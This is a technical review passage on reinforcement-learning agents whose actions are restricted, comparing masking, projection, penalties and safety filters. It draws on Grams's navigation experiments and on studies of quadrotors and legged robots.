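*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extends continuous masking to more complex convex sets. The simple formula works only when each dimension of an action has its own limits. The new methods also cover limits that depend on one another, as when the safe thrust of one quadrotor rotor depends on the thrust of the others. The ray mask pulls each action towards the centre of the allowed set, scaling its distance from the centre in proportion to how far the set extends in that direction. The generator mask has the policy choose a point in a simple box, and a linear formula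 then maps that point into the allowed set. Both give the same result as simple rescaling when the allowed set is an interval, so they too move actions that were already allowed.

Their third method, the distributional mask, sets the policy's probability to zero outside the allowed set and scales up the rest, much as discrete masking does. Allowed headings therefore keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

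All three methods assume a convex allowed set, so none can handle the drone's allowed set. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, remove this limitation for the distributional mask. The agent selects an interval with probability proportional to what the original policy gave it, then draws an action within it. They prove that this gives the correct distribution, but leave experiments with unions of intervals to future work.

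Suppose the drone's policy is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20 degrees. About 16 percent of its probability lies to the left of the obstacle and 2 percent to the right. Truncating the distribution to these two regions makes the drone go left 87 percent of the time. Projection would instead send it to exactly −20 degrees in 53 percent of cases and exactly 40 degrees in 29 percent.

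The percentages for left and right depend only on the distance from the mean and the width of the curve. A normal distribution has a single peak, so headings closer to the mean are more probable, regardless of the return they lead to. The most probable allowed heading is therefore −20, the same one that projection gives. A discrete PPO policy can give high probability to two separate headings, one on each side, so its probabilities may contain more information about good alternatives.

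A simple way to sample from the cut distribution is to draw from the original one until an allowed action comes up. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) uses this method, which works for an allowed set of any shape. With a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the drone needs between five and six draws on average. But training often reduces the standard deviation, and at 5 degrees the average is about 32,000 draws.

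Hung and colleagues reduce this problem by penalising rejected actions during training, which moves the policy towards the allowed set. The penalty doesn't help a policy whose first restriction comes after training. Stolz and colleagues (2025) cap the number of attempts (100 in their sampling test) and then switch to a random walk inside the allowed set. The walk is slower per draw, but its running time is predictable.

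### Two designs for several intervals

An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs, so a designer who wants to feed it a restriction has to decide in advance how many intervals to allow. Allowing three intervals takes six extra inputs, with unused ones set to zero, and leaves no room for a fourth. Grams proposes two designs that avoid this limit.

Multi-pass scaled TD3 runs the actor, the network that chooses actions, once for each allowed interval. In each pass, the actor receives the observation and the interval's two ends. The method then rescales the actor's output to that interval to produce one candidate action. The critic estimates the value of each candidate, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. More intervals require more passes, but the computer can run them in parallel, an idea that Grams takes from *Multi-Pass Q-Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning with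 Parameterised Action Spaces* (Bester, James and Konidaris, 2019).

The drone example has two candidates. An actor trained without restrictions has only received the interval from −110 to 110, so nobody can predict how it will react to a narrower one. If it ignored the change and output 0 for both intervals, rescaling would produce their midpoints, −65 and 75. The critic could then choose the better side, but the drone would turn much further than necessary. To propose −20, the actor would have to output 110 when it receives the left interval.

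Parameterized action masking divides the full range of headings into bins. The actor outputs one heading in each bin, the critic estimates the value of each, and a mask excludes every bin that contains a forbidden heading. Without restrictions, the agent can still fly at any heading, unlike an agent with a fixed list of nine.

Nine bins across 220 degrees are each about 24.4 degrees wide. The obstacle overlaps four of them, so the mask removes those four and the agent takes the best of the five remaining proposals. Two of the four bins are only partly blocked, so the mask also removes some allowed headings. The drone can no longer fly between −36.7 and −20 degrees or between 40 and 61.1 degrees, the allowed headings that pass closest to the obstacle.

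Grams considered masking a bin only if its proposed heading is forbidden. This would waste less of the allowed range, but a proposal that drifted into the forbidden part during training would stop receiving updates and could get stuck there. After training, proposals no longer need updates, so a designer could switch to this rule.

The design also inherits a weakness from parameterized deep Q-learning, the algorithm it builds on. The algorithm's critic receives the proposals for all the bins at once, and Bester and colleagues argue that this undermines the method's theoretical basis. The estimated value of one bin can depend on the headings proposed in others, including bins the mask has ruled out.

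Parameterized action masking can be applied after unrestricted training if the agent was built with bins from the start, because its network doesn't need the restriction as an input. Multi-pass scaled TD3, by contrast, has to learn what its interval inputs mean. With an ordinary TD3 agent, a designer can instead have the critic score a grid of allowed headings and choose the one with the highest score. This requires no retraining, but it relies on the critic's estimates for headings that the actor may rarely have tried.

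### Why penalties are different

A penalty is a negative reward for choosing a forbidden action. It affects the agent's actions only through learning. If the drone's trained policy outputs a forbidden 0, a penalty lowers its score, but the policy still outputs 0. The penalty can change the policy only if it is present during training or if training resumes.

Whenever Grams's penalty-based agent violates a restriction, it loses 20 points and the episode restarts. The agent also receives the allowed intervals as inputs, because without them it could not distinguish allowed headings from penalized ones.

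Penalizing forbidden actions doesn't guarantee compliance. If a forbidden shortcut is worth 8 points more than the best allowed route and the penalty is 5, the optimal policy takes the shortcut. *VAM* (2026), which trains language models to play chess from restricted lists of moves, treats a penalty as equivalent to a hard mask only as the penalty approaches infinity. That equivalence holds for the optimal policy, but a trained policy may still make mistakes.

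The table compares what the methods need. "Retraining" means further training with restrictions, for an agent that already has the right kind of output.

| Method | Ranking of actions | Restriction as a network input | Distance measure | Retraining | Result when the policy outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete masking of values | Yes, by estimated return | No | No | No | The best-valued of seven headings |
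| Discrete masking of logits | Yes, by probability | No | No | No | One of seven headings, usually a more probable one |
| Projection | No | No | Yes | No | −20 |
| Random replacement | No | No | No | No | Any of the 160 allowed degrees |
| Distributional mask | Yes, by probability | No | No | No | Left in 87% of cases, if the standard deviation is 20 |
| Continuous masking | No | Yes, to aim correctly | No | Yes, to aim correctly | −30 |
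| Multi-pass scaled TD3 | Yes, from the critic | Yes | No | Yes | −65 or 75, if the actor ignores the new intervals |
| Parameterized action masking | Yes, from the critic | No | No | No | The best of five proposals |
| Penalty | No | Yes, if the restriction is dynamic | No | Yes | Still 0, which is forbidden |

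## How well do agents trained without restrictions cope?

The most direct evidence comes from the navigation experiments in Grams's April 2023 thesis. Twelve kinds of agent learned to cross an empty map and then had to cross maps with obstacles without further training. On maps with 14 obstacles, a deep Q-network with masking reached the goal in 97.5 percent of its attempts. The next best agent, which combined PPO with projection, reached it in 48.75 percent. Grams looked for earlier research on dynamic restrictions that were absent during training and found none.

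### The task

The agent is a disc on a square map 15 units wide, a simplified version of the drone in the earlier examples. It starts near the bottom left corner and has to come within half a unit of a goal towards the top right. At each step it turns by an angle between −110 and 110 degrees and then moves one unit, so it can't reverse in a single step. The direct route takes about 15 steps, and each attempt is limited to 40.

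The agent observes its position, the direction it is facing, the distance and angle to the goal, and the number of steps it has taken, but not the obstacles. Headings that lead off the map or into a collision are forbidden.

Reaching the goal earns 50 points. Every other step earns 5 points per unit of progress towards the goal, minus a penalty that grows by 0.05 with each step. By this formula, a direct route earns about 115 points and a route of 21 steps about 110. An agent that gets stuck halfway and uses up its 40 steps finishes slightly below zero. The returns therefore depend much more on whether an agent reached the goal than on how direct its route was.

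Each agent trained for 50,000 steps with the same start, the same goal and no obstacles. Grams repeated the training with six random seeds and tested each resulting policy on 40 maps, for a total of 240 attempts per method. An automated search had chosen the learning rate and other settings separately for every method except masked PPO, where a mistake occurred.

In the first test, a single obstacle stood in the centre of the map, on the direct route. Its size varied from 0.2 to 6.8 units, so it hardly mattered in some cases and required a long detour in others. The second test used 14 obstacles of 0.5 to 1.5 units, mostly near the centre.

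Grams left some policies out of the first test because their paths didn't pass through the middle of the map and would have missed the obstacle. This removed one of the six training runs for TD3 with projection and two for parameterized action masking.

### The results

The table gives the average return for each method and, in brackets, the share of attempts that reached the goal. "Restriction as input" means the agent's network received the allowed intervals along with the observation. The results without obstacles come from only six attempts per method, one for each training run.

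| Method | Restriction as input | No obstacles | One obstacle | 14 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, discrete masking | No | 113.80 (100%) | 111.75 (100%) | 108.31 (97.5%) |
| PPO, projection | Yes | 115.12 (100%) | 109.43 (97.5%) | 55.10 (48.75%) |
| PPO, continuous masking | Yes | 114.81 (100%) | 97.91 (87.08%) | 52.71 (45%) |
| PPO, random replacement | Yes | 114.87 (100%) | 102.94 (94.17%) | 49.73 (45%) |
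| PPO, discrete masking | No | 73.06 (66.67%) | 49.40 (47.08%) | 33.38 (31.67%) |
| TD3, continuous masking | Yes | 114.27 (100%) | 89.33 (79.58%) | 21.01 (20.42%) |
| TD3, random replacement | Yes | 114.13 (100%) | 78.09 (69.58%) | 18.34 (18.33%) |
| Parameterized action masking | No | 11.88 (16.67%) | 16.76 (16.88%) | 10.04 (12.08%) |
| TD3, projection | Yes | 91.46 (83.33%) | 73.11 (65.5%) | 4.36 (8.33%) |
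| Multi-pass scaled TD3 | Yes | 115.53 (100%) | 84.01 (77.5%) | 5.35 (5.83%) |
| PPO, penalty | Yes | 115.16 (100%) | 56.33 (45.83%) | 1.27 (0.42%) |
| TD3, penalty | Yes | 114.57 (100%) | 49.22 (41.25%) | −10.83 (0.42%) |

With a single obstacle, several methods coped. PPO with projection had a return only about 2 points below the masked Q-network's, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Even with random replacement, PPO reached the goal in 94 percent of attempts.

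On the maps with 14 obstacles, the masked Q-network outperformed every other method in both return and success rate, and these differences were statistically significant at the 0.01 level. Its success rate was also consistent across its six training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.87 percentage points, which implies that every run succeeded on at least 90 percent of the maps. The same calculation implies that no run of multi-pass scaled TD3 succeeded on more than 15 percent.

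Most of the loss for PPO with projection was avoidable. Its score fell from 115.12 to 55.10, a restriction drop of about 60 points. The masked Q-network scored 108.31 on the same maps, so the restricted optimum is at least that high and the shortfall of PPO with projection is at least 53 points. Some of the masked Q-network's 5.5-point drop must be unavoidable, because obstacles on the direct route force a detour.

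The percentage of headings that a restriction forbids again turns out to be a poor guide to difficulty. On the crowded maps, the masked Q-network could choose from 65.5 percent of the full range on average and multi-pass scaled TD3 from 64.7 percent, yet one nearly always reached the goal and the other hardly ever did. (An agent's own route affects this figure, since one that fails to get past the obstacles keeps running into them.)

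The choice of correction method made little difference. On the crowded maps, PPO succeeded in 45 to 48.75 percent of attempts with projection, continuous masking or random replacement, and Grams found no significant difference in return among the three. Since random replacement ignores the heading the policy chose and projection did no better, that heading can't have helped much.

The learning algorithm seems to have mattered more. TD3 did 25 to 40 percentage points worse than PPO with each of the three corrections, although the difference in returns was statistically significant only between the two projection agents. Grams suspects the cause was the settings, to which TD3 is very sensitive, and notes that TD3 was designed for harder tasks with many action dimensions.

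The two agents that learned from penalties alone each reached the goal only once in 240 attempts. They had learned to stay inside the map but not to avoid obstacles.

Grams also reports path lengths, but these must be averages over successful attempts only, since PPO with penalties averages exactly 20 steps on the crowded maps. A method that succeeds only on easy maps can therefore appear efficient. The figures are more informative for the masked Q-network, which nearly always succeeded. It averaged 18.8 steps without obstacles, 20.5 with one and 21.5 with 14. Most PPO agents needed only 15 steps on the empty map, so the masked Q-network, which coped best with obstacles, had not learned the shortest route without them.

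### How the agents failed

Grams examined drawings of the agents' paths and found that the agents had more trouble the further a detour took them from their learned route. A PPO agent continued smoothly to the goal after a small deviation, but after a large one it began to veer about and often missed the goal. This observation rests on inspection, as the thesis doesn't measure how far a detour departs from the learned route or break down the single-obstacle results by obstacle size.

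The training setup makes such a pattern likely. Every attempt had the same start and goal, so once an agent had learned the direct route, nearly all its new experience came from that route. A large detour takes the agent to a part of the map it last visited early in training, if at all, and leaves it facing an unusual direction.

Some agents also flew in circles. The policy chooses a forbidden heading, and the correction sends the agent in another direction. A few steps later, the agent is back in almost the same position, and the same choice and correction follow. A complete loop takes at least four steps, because a three-step loop would need 120-degree turns, so ten loops would use up an entire attempt.

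Loops appeared with every method except the masked Q-network. They were less common with random replacement than with methods that always replace a given forbidden heading with the same allowed one. Agents usually escaped after a few rounds. The step count in the observation may have helped them escape, since it changes even when everything else repeats.

Projection probably did poorly because the policy chose poor headings in situations it had not met before. Grams believes that in this environment the nearest allowed heading is close to the most efficient way past an obstacle, so projection should work well as long as the policy keeps choosing headings towards the goal. PPO with the same projection rule reached the goal in 95 percent of attempts on these crowded maps when it had trained among obstacles.

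### Did the stored action values make the difference?

Grams attributes the masked Q-network's success to the way it learns. It keeps a value for each of its nine headings and doesn't have to learn any rescaling. The lack of rescaling can't explain the whole result, since projection and random replacement don't involve rescaling either.

An explanation based on stored values fits the theory, since obstacles on these maps lower the value of nearby states by similar amounts. A detour adds only a few steps, and the program that places the obstacles keeps a minimum distance between them to avoid dead ends. An agent is therefore unlikely to meet a trap like the one in the left-or-right example.

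The limit on turning may have helped too. Suppose the agent reaches a wide wall directly between it and the goal. It turns left and takes one step along the wall, which puts it slightly further from the goal. If it could reverse, the highest-valued move would be back to its previous position, which is closer to the goal, and it would go back and forth forever. But with turns limited to 110 degrees, it can only continue along the wall or turn away from it. For obstacles of the size in these tests, continuing usually leaves it closer to the goal than turning away. After a few steps, it passes the corner and can turn towards the goal again. The same learned values might fail if the agent could turn round on the spot.

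#### Unfamiliar inputs

The gap between the methods may instead come from a difference in their inputs. Unlike the masked Q-network, nine of the twelve agents received the restrictions as inputs to their networks, and at test time these inputs took values that were rare or absent in training.

For all but one of the nine, the network had room for eight intervals, which added 16 inputs to the six in the observation. On an empty map, away from the border, the first two of these 16 inputs were −110 and 110 and the rest were zero. If an obstacle blocks every heading between −20 and 40, the inputs become −110, −20, 40 and 110, followed by twelve zeros. The third and fourth inputs had been zero for nearly all of training. Training can't adjust the weight on an input while that input is zero, so the weights on these two were probably still close to their random starting values. When the two inputs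 become 40 and 110, they can push the network's output in an arbitrary direction.

Multi-pass scaled TD3 receives only one interval at a time, but it too had learned almost entirely with −110 and 110.

This explanation also accounts for why performance got worse with more obstacles, since an agent on a crowded map meets unfamiliar inputs at many more steps than one with a single obstacle to pass. But the explanation doesn't account for why TD3 did so much worse than PPO with the same inputs and corrections.

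The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the one agent that coped well differed from the others in both respects. It had values for all its actions and no restriction inputs. Multi-pass scaled TD3 also uses action values, but it compares only one candidate heading per interval. On the crowded maps there were 1.5 intervals on average, so its critic often had only one heading to evaluate.

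#### The comparison that went wrong

Masked PPO could have helped to show whether action values were the decisive factor. Like the masked Q-network, it chose from a list of headings and received no restriction inputs, but it had no action values. If it had coped as well as the Q-network, action values could hardly have been decisive.

Grams mistakenly trained it with settings chosen for PPO with continuous masking and had no time to repeat the search for settings. Only four of its six training runs reached the goal on the empty map.

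With 14 obstacles, the agent succeeded in 31.67 percent of attempts, with a standard deviation of 4.65 points between runs. No run can therefore have succeeded on more than 40 percent of the maps, not even the four runs that had no trouble without obstacles. Leaving out the restriction inputs was evidently not enough to make an agent cope. This favours Grams's explanation, but only weakly, because a badly configured agent may have failed for other reasons.

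Parameterized action masking also estimated action values and received no information about restrictions as input, but it never learned the basic task. Its value estimates rose throughout training, came close to the highest achievable return after about 20,000 steps, and then became unstable. Its low scores with obstacles therefore don't show how well the design would cope if it had learned the task.

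#### More varied experience

The masked Q-network also explored far more than some of the other agents. It chose a random heading 80 percent of the time at the start of training, and this share fell to 1 percent only at the end. If the decline was steady, about 20,000 of its 50,000 steps were random. Its replay buffer, which stored past steps for it to learn from, could hold 50,000 steps, so it kept all of them.

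At first, multi-pass scaled TD3 chose 20 percent of its actions at random, and this share fell to 1 percent after 15,000 steps. It took about 2,000 random steps during training, although it also added noise to its other actions. Its replay buffer held only the most recent 32,410 steps, so by the end of training it had overwritten all the steps from the early period, when most of the random ones occurred. PPO has no replay buffer and learns only from the steps its latest policy has just taken.

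The masked Q-network may therefore have coped well partly because it had tried many headings in many places. An agent needs that experience to estimate the value of its second-best actions accurately. Storing action values and exploring widely may both have been necessary.

#### Restrictions at the border

Every agent faced some restrictions during training, because headings that led off the map were never available. The border restricted agents most early in training, when they still wandered. TD3 with continuous masking at first had less than 150 of its 220 degrees available on average, but nearly the full range by the end of training. The border restrictions are not dynamic, since they depend on the agent's position and direction, both of which it observes. They also usually leave a single interval of available headings.

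The border gave the masked Q-network some practice at choosing among the remaining headings. The other agents may have learned something less useful there. Grams suggests that they could mistake an obstacle for the edge of the map. An agent should turn back towards the interior when the edge blocks its heading, but it has to get past an obstacle.

#### How the explanations could be tested

Grams has published the code and the trained agents, which would make two of the missing comparisons fairly easy to run. The first is to give PPO with projection the input values of an empty map at every step, while projection continues to enforce the real restrictions. A sharp rise in its success rate would mean that the unfamiliar inputs had caused its failures. The second is to use the critic of a trained TD3 agent to score nine evenly spaced headings and take the best allowed one. If that agent then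 coped with the restrictions, the result would support the explanation based on action values. Testing whether exploration mattered would require training a new Q-network with fewer random steps.

### More complicated actions

For complex restrictions that were absent from training, Grams recommends dividing the range of actions into a list and masking a deep Q-network. That is easy in this task because the action is a single angle and nine headings were enough. With nine choices per angle, two angles would give 81 combinations, and a robot arm with six joints would give 531,441. The network would need a good estimate for every combination that could be the best one left after restrictions are applied.

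The restrictions in these tests were also fairly simple. Even on the crowded maps, the agents had an average of only 1.3 to 1.5 separate intervals available, so they seldom had to choose between several.

### Later work

Grams later helped build DRAMA, a software package that makes such experiments easier to set up. *DRAMA at the PettingZoo* (Oesterle, Grams and Bartelt, 2024) presents the software and some possible uses but doesn't repeat the comparison between methods.

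Most other research on restricting actions has had a different aim. For example, the continuous masks that Stolz and colleagues introduced in 2024 exclude irrelevant actions during training so that agents learn faster. The closest recent experiment is in *Dynamic Harness Search* (2026), which reports that a trained policy for assembling teams of language-model agents lost 9.1 or 1.5 percent in accuracy, depending on which of its actions remained available.

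Nobody appears to have repeated the navigation experiment itself, either with the configuration error corrected or in a different environment. The masked Q-network's 97.5 percent figure is still based on six training runs in one simulated task.

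## How much does training with restrictions help?

Training with restrictions helps most when an agent copes badly without it. Grams trained the same twelve kinds of navigation agent again, this time among moving obstacles, and repeated the tests. On maps with 14 obstacles, the return of multi-pass scaled TD3 rose from 5.35 to 110.73. The masked Q-network, which had already coped well, improved only from 108.31 to 112.14. Robots whose actions pass through a safety filter also tend to do better if they trained with the filter, though in one set of experiments a simple penalty during training helped nearly as much.

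### Navigation agents that trained among obstacles

Each training attempt began with four obstacles at random positions, which moved back and forth at a tenth of the agent's speed. The obstacles measured 0.25 to 1.75 units, much like those on the crowded test maps. Each method again had six training runs and was tested on the same maps as before, but training lasted 800,000 steps instead of 50,000.

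The first four columns of figures are for maps with 14 obstacles. The last gives the training benefit on maps with a single obstacle.

| Method | Return, trained without obstacles | Return, trained with obstacles | Training benefit | Success rate, trained with obstacles | Training benefit, one obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-pass scaled TD3 | 5.35 | 110.73 | +105.38 | 99.17% | +26.81 |
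| TD3, projection | 4.36 | 107.36 | +103.00 | 95.00% | +41.12 |
| TD3, continuous masking | 21.01 | 113.88 | +92.87 | 99.17% | +21.20 |
| TD3, random replacement | 18.34 | 106.85 | +88.51 | 95.42% | +34.13 |
| PPO, projection | 55.10 | 110.61 | +55.51 | 95.00% | −18.70 |
| TD3, penalty | −10.83 | 43.94 | +54.77 | 33.75% | +57.81 |
| PPO, continuous masking | 52.71 | 106.80 | +54.09 | unclear | +13.70 |
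| PPO, random replacement | 49.73 | 94.56 | +44.83 | 83.33% | +1.89 |
| PPO, discrete masking | 33.38 | 67.56 | +34.18 | unclear | +46.36 |
| PPO, penalty | 1.27 | 12.70 | +11.43 | 6.67% | +34.44 |
| Deep Q-network, discrete masking | 108.31 | 112.14 | +3.83 | 96.25% | +3.59 |
| Parameterized action masking | 10.04 | −10.87 | −20.91 | 0.00% | −14.09 |

Two success rates in the thesis, 86.03 and 82.01 percent, seem to result from a copying error, so the actual rates are unclear. They match the shares of allowed actions in the single-obstacle test exactly, and neither corresponds to a whole number of successes in 240 attempts.

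The masked Q-network's benefit of 3.83 points is small enough to be chance. On the empty map, its return rose by almost the same amount, from 113.80 to 117.61, and its average route shortened from 18.8 steps to 16. Its restriction drop stayed at about 5.5 points. The longer training therefore seems to have improved its direct route without making it better at getting round obstacles.

By contrast, returns on the empty map hardly changed for multi-pass scaled TD3 and PPO with projection, so nearly all of their improvement on the crowded maps came from handling obstacles better.

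Training with obstacles also changed the ranking of the learning algorithms. After training without obstacles, PPO did better than TD3 with all three corrections (projection, continuous masking and random replacement). After training with obstacles, TD3 did better with continuous masking and random replacement, and the two were about equal with projection. Testing agents trained without restrictions is therefore a poor way to choose an algorithm for training with restrictions.

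Training among obstacles raised TD3's success rate with random replacement from 18 to 95 percent. The method still replaced forbidden headings with random ones, so the policy itself must have learned to choose better headings. The experiment can't show whether it did so by avoiding forbidden headings or by recovering from the random turns, but the training could teach both. The inputs that describe the allowed intervals now varied during training, so the network could learn what they meant, and detours took the agent to parts of the map that the direct route misses.

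Penalties still didn't make agents comply reliably on crowded maps. With one obstacle, the penalty-trained TD3 agents reached the goal in 94 percent of attempts and the PPO agents in 78 percent. With 14 obstacles, these rates fell to 33.75 percent for TD3 and 6.67 percent for PPO. A crowded map requires many correct choices in a row, and for these agents a single violation ends the attempt.

Two agents got worse. Parameterized action masking again failed to learn the task. PPO with projection improved greatly on the crowded maps, but its success rate on the single-obstacle maps fell from 97.5 to 80 percent. The single obstacle could measure up to 6.8 units, almost four times the largest one in training. Successful attempts took 16.4 steps on average, barely more than the direct route, and Grams suggests the failures may have come on maps with larger obstacles. The policy may have learned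 to fly straight at small obstacles and rely on projection to steer around them.

The benefits in the table can't be attributed to restrictions alone, because one group trained for sixteen times as many steps as the other. The extra steps alone probably can't explain the largest benefits. Multi-pass scaled TD3 solved more than 80 percent of its training attempts after only 8,000 steps among obstacles, and more practice on an empty map would mostly have meant repeating the direct route. But the groups' settings also differed. For example, the replay buffer of multi-pass scaled TD3 held 45,168 steps instead of 32,410, and masked PPO had new settings that Grams chose by hand. A cleaner comparison would give both groups 800,000 steps and the same settings.

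### Safety filters and chattering

In the navigation task, the restrictions ruled out only headings that would cause a collision at the next step. A safety filter replaces any proposed action that would break a limit now or make a later violation unavoidable, usually with the closest safe action. A drone flying fast towards a wall has to brake well before it gets there, so checking only the next step would detect the danger too late.

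*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested a filter of this kind on a small quadrotor. At every control step, the filter uses a model of the quadrotor's motion to plan a short flight, 20 steps long in the simulation. The planned flight must stay within the limits, even if the model is slightly wrong, and end in a state from which a simple backup controller could keep the quadrotor safe. Among the plans that meet these conditions, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy would do. It carries out only the first step and then plans again.

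The resulting restrictions are persistent but not dynamic, because they depend on the quadrotor's position, speed and orientation, all of which the policy observes. A policy could therefore learn them without a list of allowed actions.

A policy trained without the filter may keep steering the quadrotor towards a limit. Each time, the filter pushes the quadrotor away, so it jerks back and forth. Engineers call this chattering, and it resembles the loops in the navigation task.

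Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure chattering by how quickly the control inputs change. If u_k is the list of inputs at step k and δt is the length of a step, the measure is

√( sum over k of ‖(u_k − u_(k−1)) / δt‖² )

A smooth flight has a low value. The measure also counts jerky movements unrelated to the filter, so a high value alone doesn't prove that the policy and the filter conflict.

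### A quadrotor that trained with its filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made three changes to the training of a PPO policy:

- The filter corrects unsafe actions during training too.
- The policy loses reward for each correction, in proportion to its squared size. A weight α sets how strong this penalty is.
- Each training episode starts in a state from which the filter can keep the quadrotor safe.

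In simulation, the task was to fly a three-dimensional figure-eight in five seconds. The reward at each of the 250 steps was exp(−2d²), where d is the distance in metres from the ideal path, so a perfect flight would earn 250. The position limits were 5 percent tighter than the figure-eight, so a perfect flight was impossible. Each version had five training runs and flew from 100 different starting states.

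Some policies trained without a filter but lost a fixed amount of reward whenever they broke a limit. The table includes the best of these, whose penalty was 0.1 per step.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter | Input change with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
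| All three changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |

Only the policy trained without a filter or penalty first encountered the restrictions after training. Adding the filter lowered its score by 21.9 points. The best policy trained with the filter scored 13.9 points higher than this policy did with the filter added, a benefit of about 7 percent. It also flew more smoothly, with less than half the input change.

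However, penalizing violations gained 10.1 of those 13.9 points without any filter in training. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning where the limits are, which a policy can do without the filter's corrections. Learning this way was not safe, since the penalized policy broke a limit in 67 percent of its training steps, compared with 0.22 percent when all three changes were used.

The filter also slowed each training step from 2.3 to 11.6 milliseconds, because it had to plan a flight each time. But the policy trained with the filter passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than the one trained with neither filter nor penalty.

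Training with restrictions can make a policy perform worse once they are removed, as the third column of the table shows. When the researchers removed the filter, the return of the policy with α = 1 fell from 214.1 to 31.2. The policy had apparently come to rely on the filter to correct its flying, which is a problem if a restriction may later be lifted, as with a temporary flight ban. With the stronger correction penalty, α = 10, the average return stayed the same without the filter, although individual results varied widely. In the navigation task, by contrast, every agent that learned the task among obstacles still reached the goal when there were none.

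The researchers then flew a real quadrotor twice around a flat figure-eight in 15 seconds, five times with each policy. The maximum return was 375. The policy trained with neither filter nor penalty averaged 263.5 and the one trained with all three changes (α = 1) averaged 316.1, a training benefit of 52.6 points, or 20 percent. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest the benefit was larger than in simulation because the filter was more cautious on the real quadrotor, so adding it after training changed the environment more. A penalty for violations again achieved nearly as much, with an average return of 311.7.

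### When a filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained with a good enough filter need not end up worse than one that learned the limits in some other way, even though the filter removes options.

Call a state safe if the agent can be certain of avoiding failure from there on, provided it acts correctly. An action is safe if it is certain to lead to another safe state. A perfect filter φ turns the proposed action a in state s into φ(s, a) according to two rules:

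- φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
- If a is already safe, then φ(s, a) = a.

The filtered environment is the original task with this filter built in. When the agent proposes action a in state s, it receives the reward and next state that φ(s, a) would produce. By the theorem, if a policy's return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible there, then its return in the original task with the same filter is within ε of the best that any safe policy could achieve.

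With a perfect filter, the best return in the filtered environment equals that of the best safe policy. It is at least as high because the filter leaves a safe policy's actions alone, so every safe policy earns the same return with the filter as without it. It can't be higher because the filter lets through only safe actions, whatever a policy proposes, and some safe policy could have chosen those actions itself. Training in the filtered environment can therefore bring the shortfall as close to zero as the learning algorithm allows.

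The proof assumes that the filter is perfect, that the filter and the task's rewards and dynamics do not change over time, that rewards are bounded, and that every training episode begins in a safe state. A filter that is too cautious breaks the second of its two rules, so the policy may learn the best behaviour the filter permits and still earn less than the best safe policy.

The theorem doesn't cover a filter added after training, because the policy was never close to optimal in the filtered environment. In the left-or-right example, suppose that action a, which brings the reward of 10, now also leads to a failure. A perfect filter still allows going left, because the harmless action b is available there. A policy trained without the filter goes left, and the filter keeps it safe by replacing a with b, which gives a reward of 0. A policy trained with the filter is also safe, but it goes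 right and gets 8, the optimal reward in the filtered environment.

A policy that is optimal without the safety filter and never proposes an unsafe action stays optimal when the filter is added, because the filter never intervenes. For any other policy, adding a perfect filter after training guarantees safety but not a good return. The same problem arises if the filter changes after training, for instance when a new no-fly zone makes it stricter.

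Oh and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive round a circle without hitting anything. They used learned filters that only approximate a perfect one. Policies trained with a filter did at least as well as those trained without one, and one of the two filters prevented every violation during training. But no policy was trained without a filter and then given one, so these experiments can't measure how much training with a filter helps.

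### Robots that received a filter late

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison, using two simulated four-legged robots on a small field. In the symmetric game, each robot tries to reach the other's end first. In the asymmetric game, one attacks and the other defends until time runs out. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

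The researchers first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to force the robot into a violation. They then trained a playing policy with the filter in place and kept the same filter for the tests. For comparison, they trained policies with four standard methods that discourage violations without a filter, and tested each policy with and without the filter. Each win rate in the table comes from 31,200 games against the other policies.

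| Training method | Symmetric game, no filter | Symmetric game, filter in test | Asymmetric game, no filter | Asymmetric game, filter in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation ends the episode | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Limit on expected violations | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Adjustable penalty for violations | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
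| Filter throughout training | not tested | 76.5% | not tested | 77.5% |

In the symmetric game, the late filter raised the share of games without a violation by 3 to 22 percentage points for all four policies. Win rates rose by at most 7.4 points, and one fell, even though a violation means immediate defeat and fewer violations should therefore have led to more wins.

The late filter did more harm in the asymmetric game. With the filter, the policy that had trained with an adjustable penalty avoided violations in 75.7 percent of games, up from 67.6 percent, but its win rate fell from 63.0 to 49.5 percent. The filter evidently caused more defeats than it prevented. For the policy whose training episodes ended at a violation, the win rate fell by 22 points and safety didn't improve. Wu and colleagues explain that such policies keep proposing unsafe actions in some situations, so the filter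 intervenes often and disrupts their play.

In the symmetric game, the policy that trained with the filter had a win rate 23 percentage points higher than the best policy that got the filter only after training. In the asymmetric game, the lead was 28 points. Experience with the filter may not explain the whole lead, because the other policies had to learn to play and to avoid violations at the same time, and some may have learned to play less well. The drops in the asymmetric game are better evidence that adding a filter after training can hurt, because the policy is the same with and without the filter.

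Wu and colleagues also extend the theorem about perfect filters to two-player games. If neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy in the filtered game, neither can do so in the original game, as long as both keep to safe strategies. As in the single-agent theorem, each player must keep the filter it trained with.

### The Indoor-Training Effect

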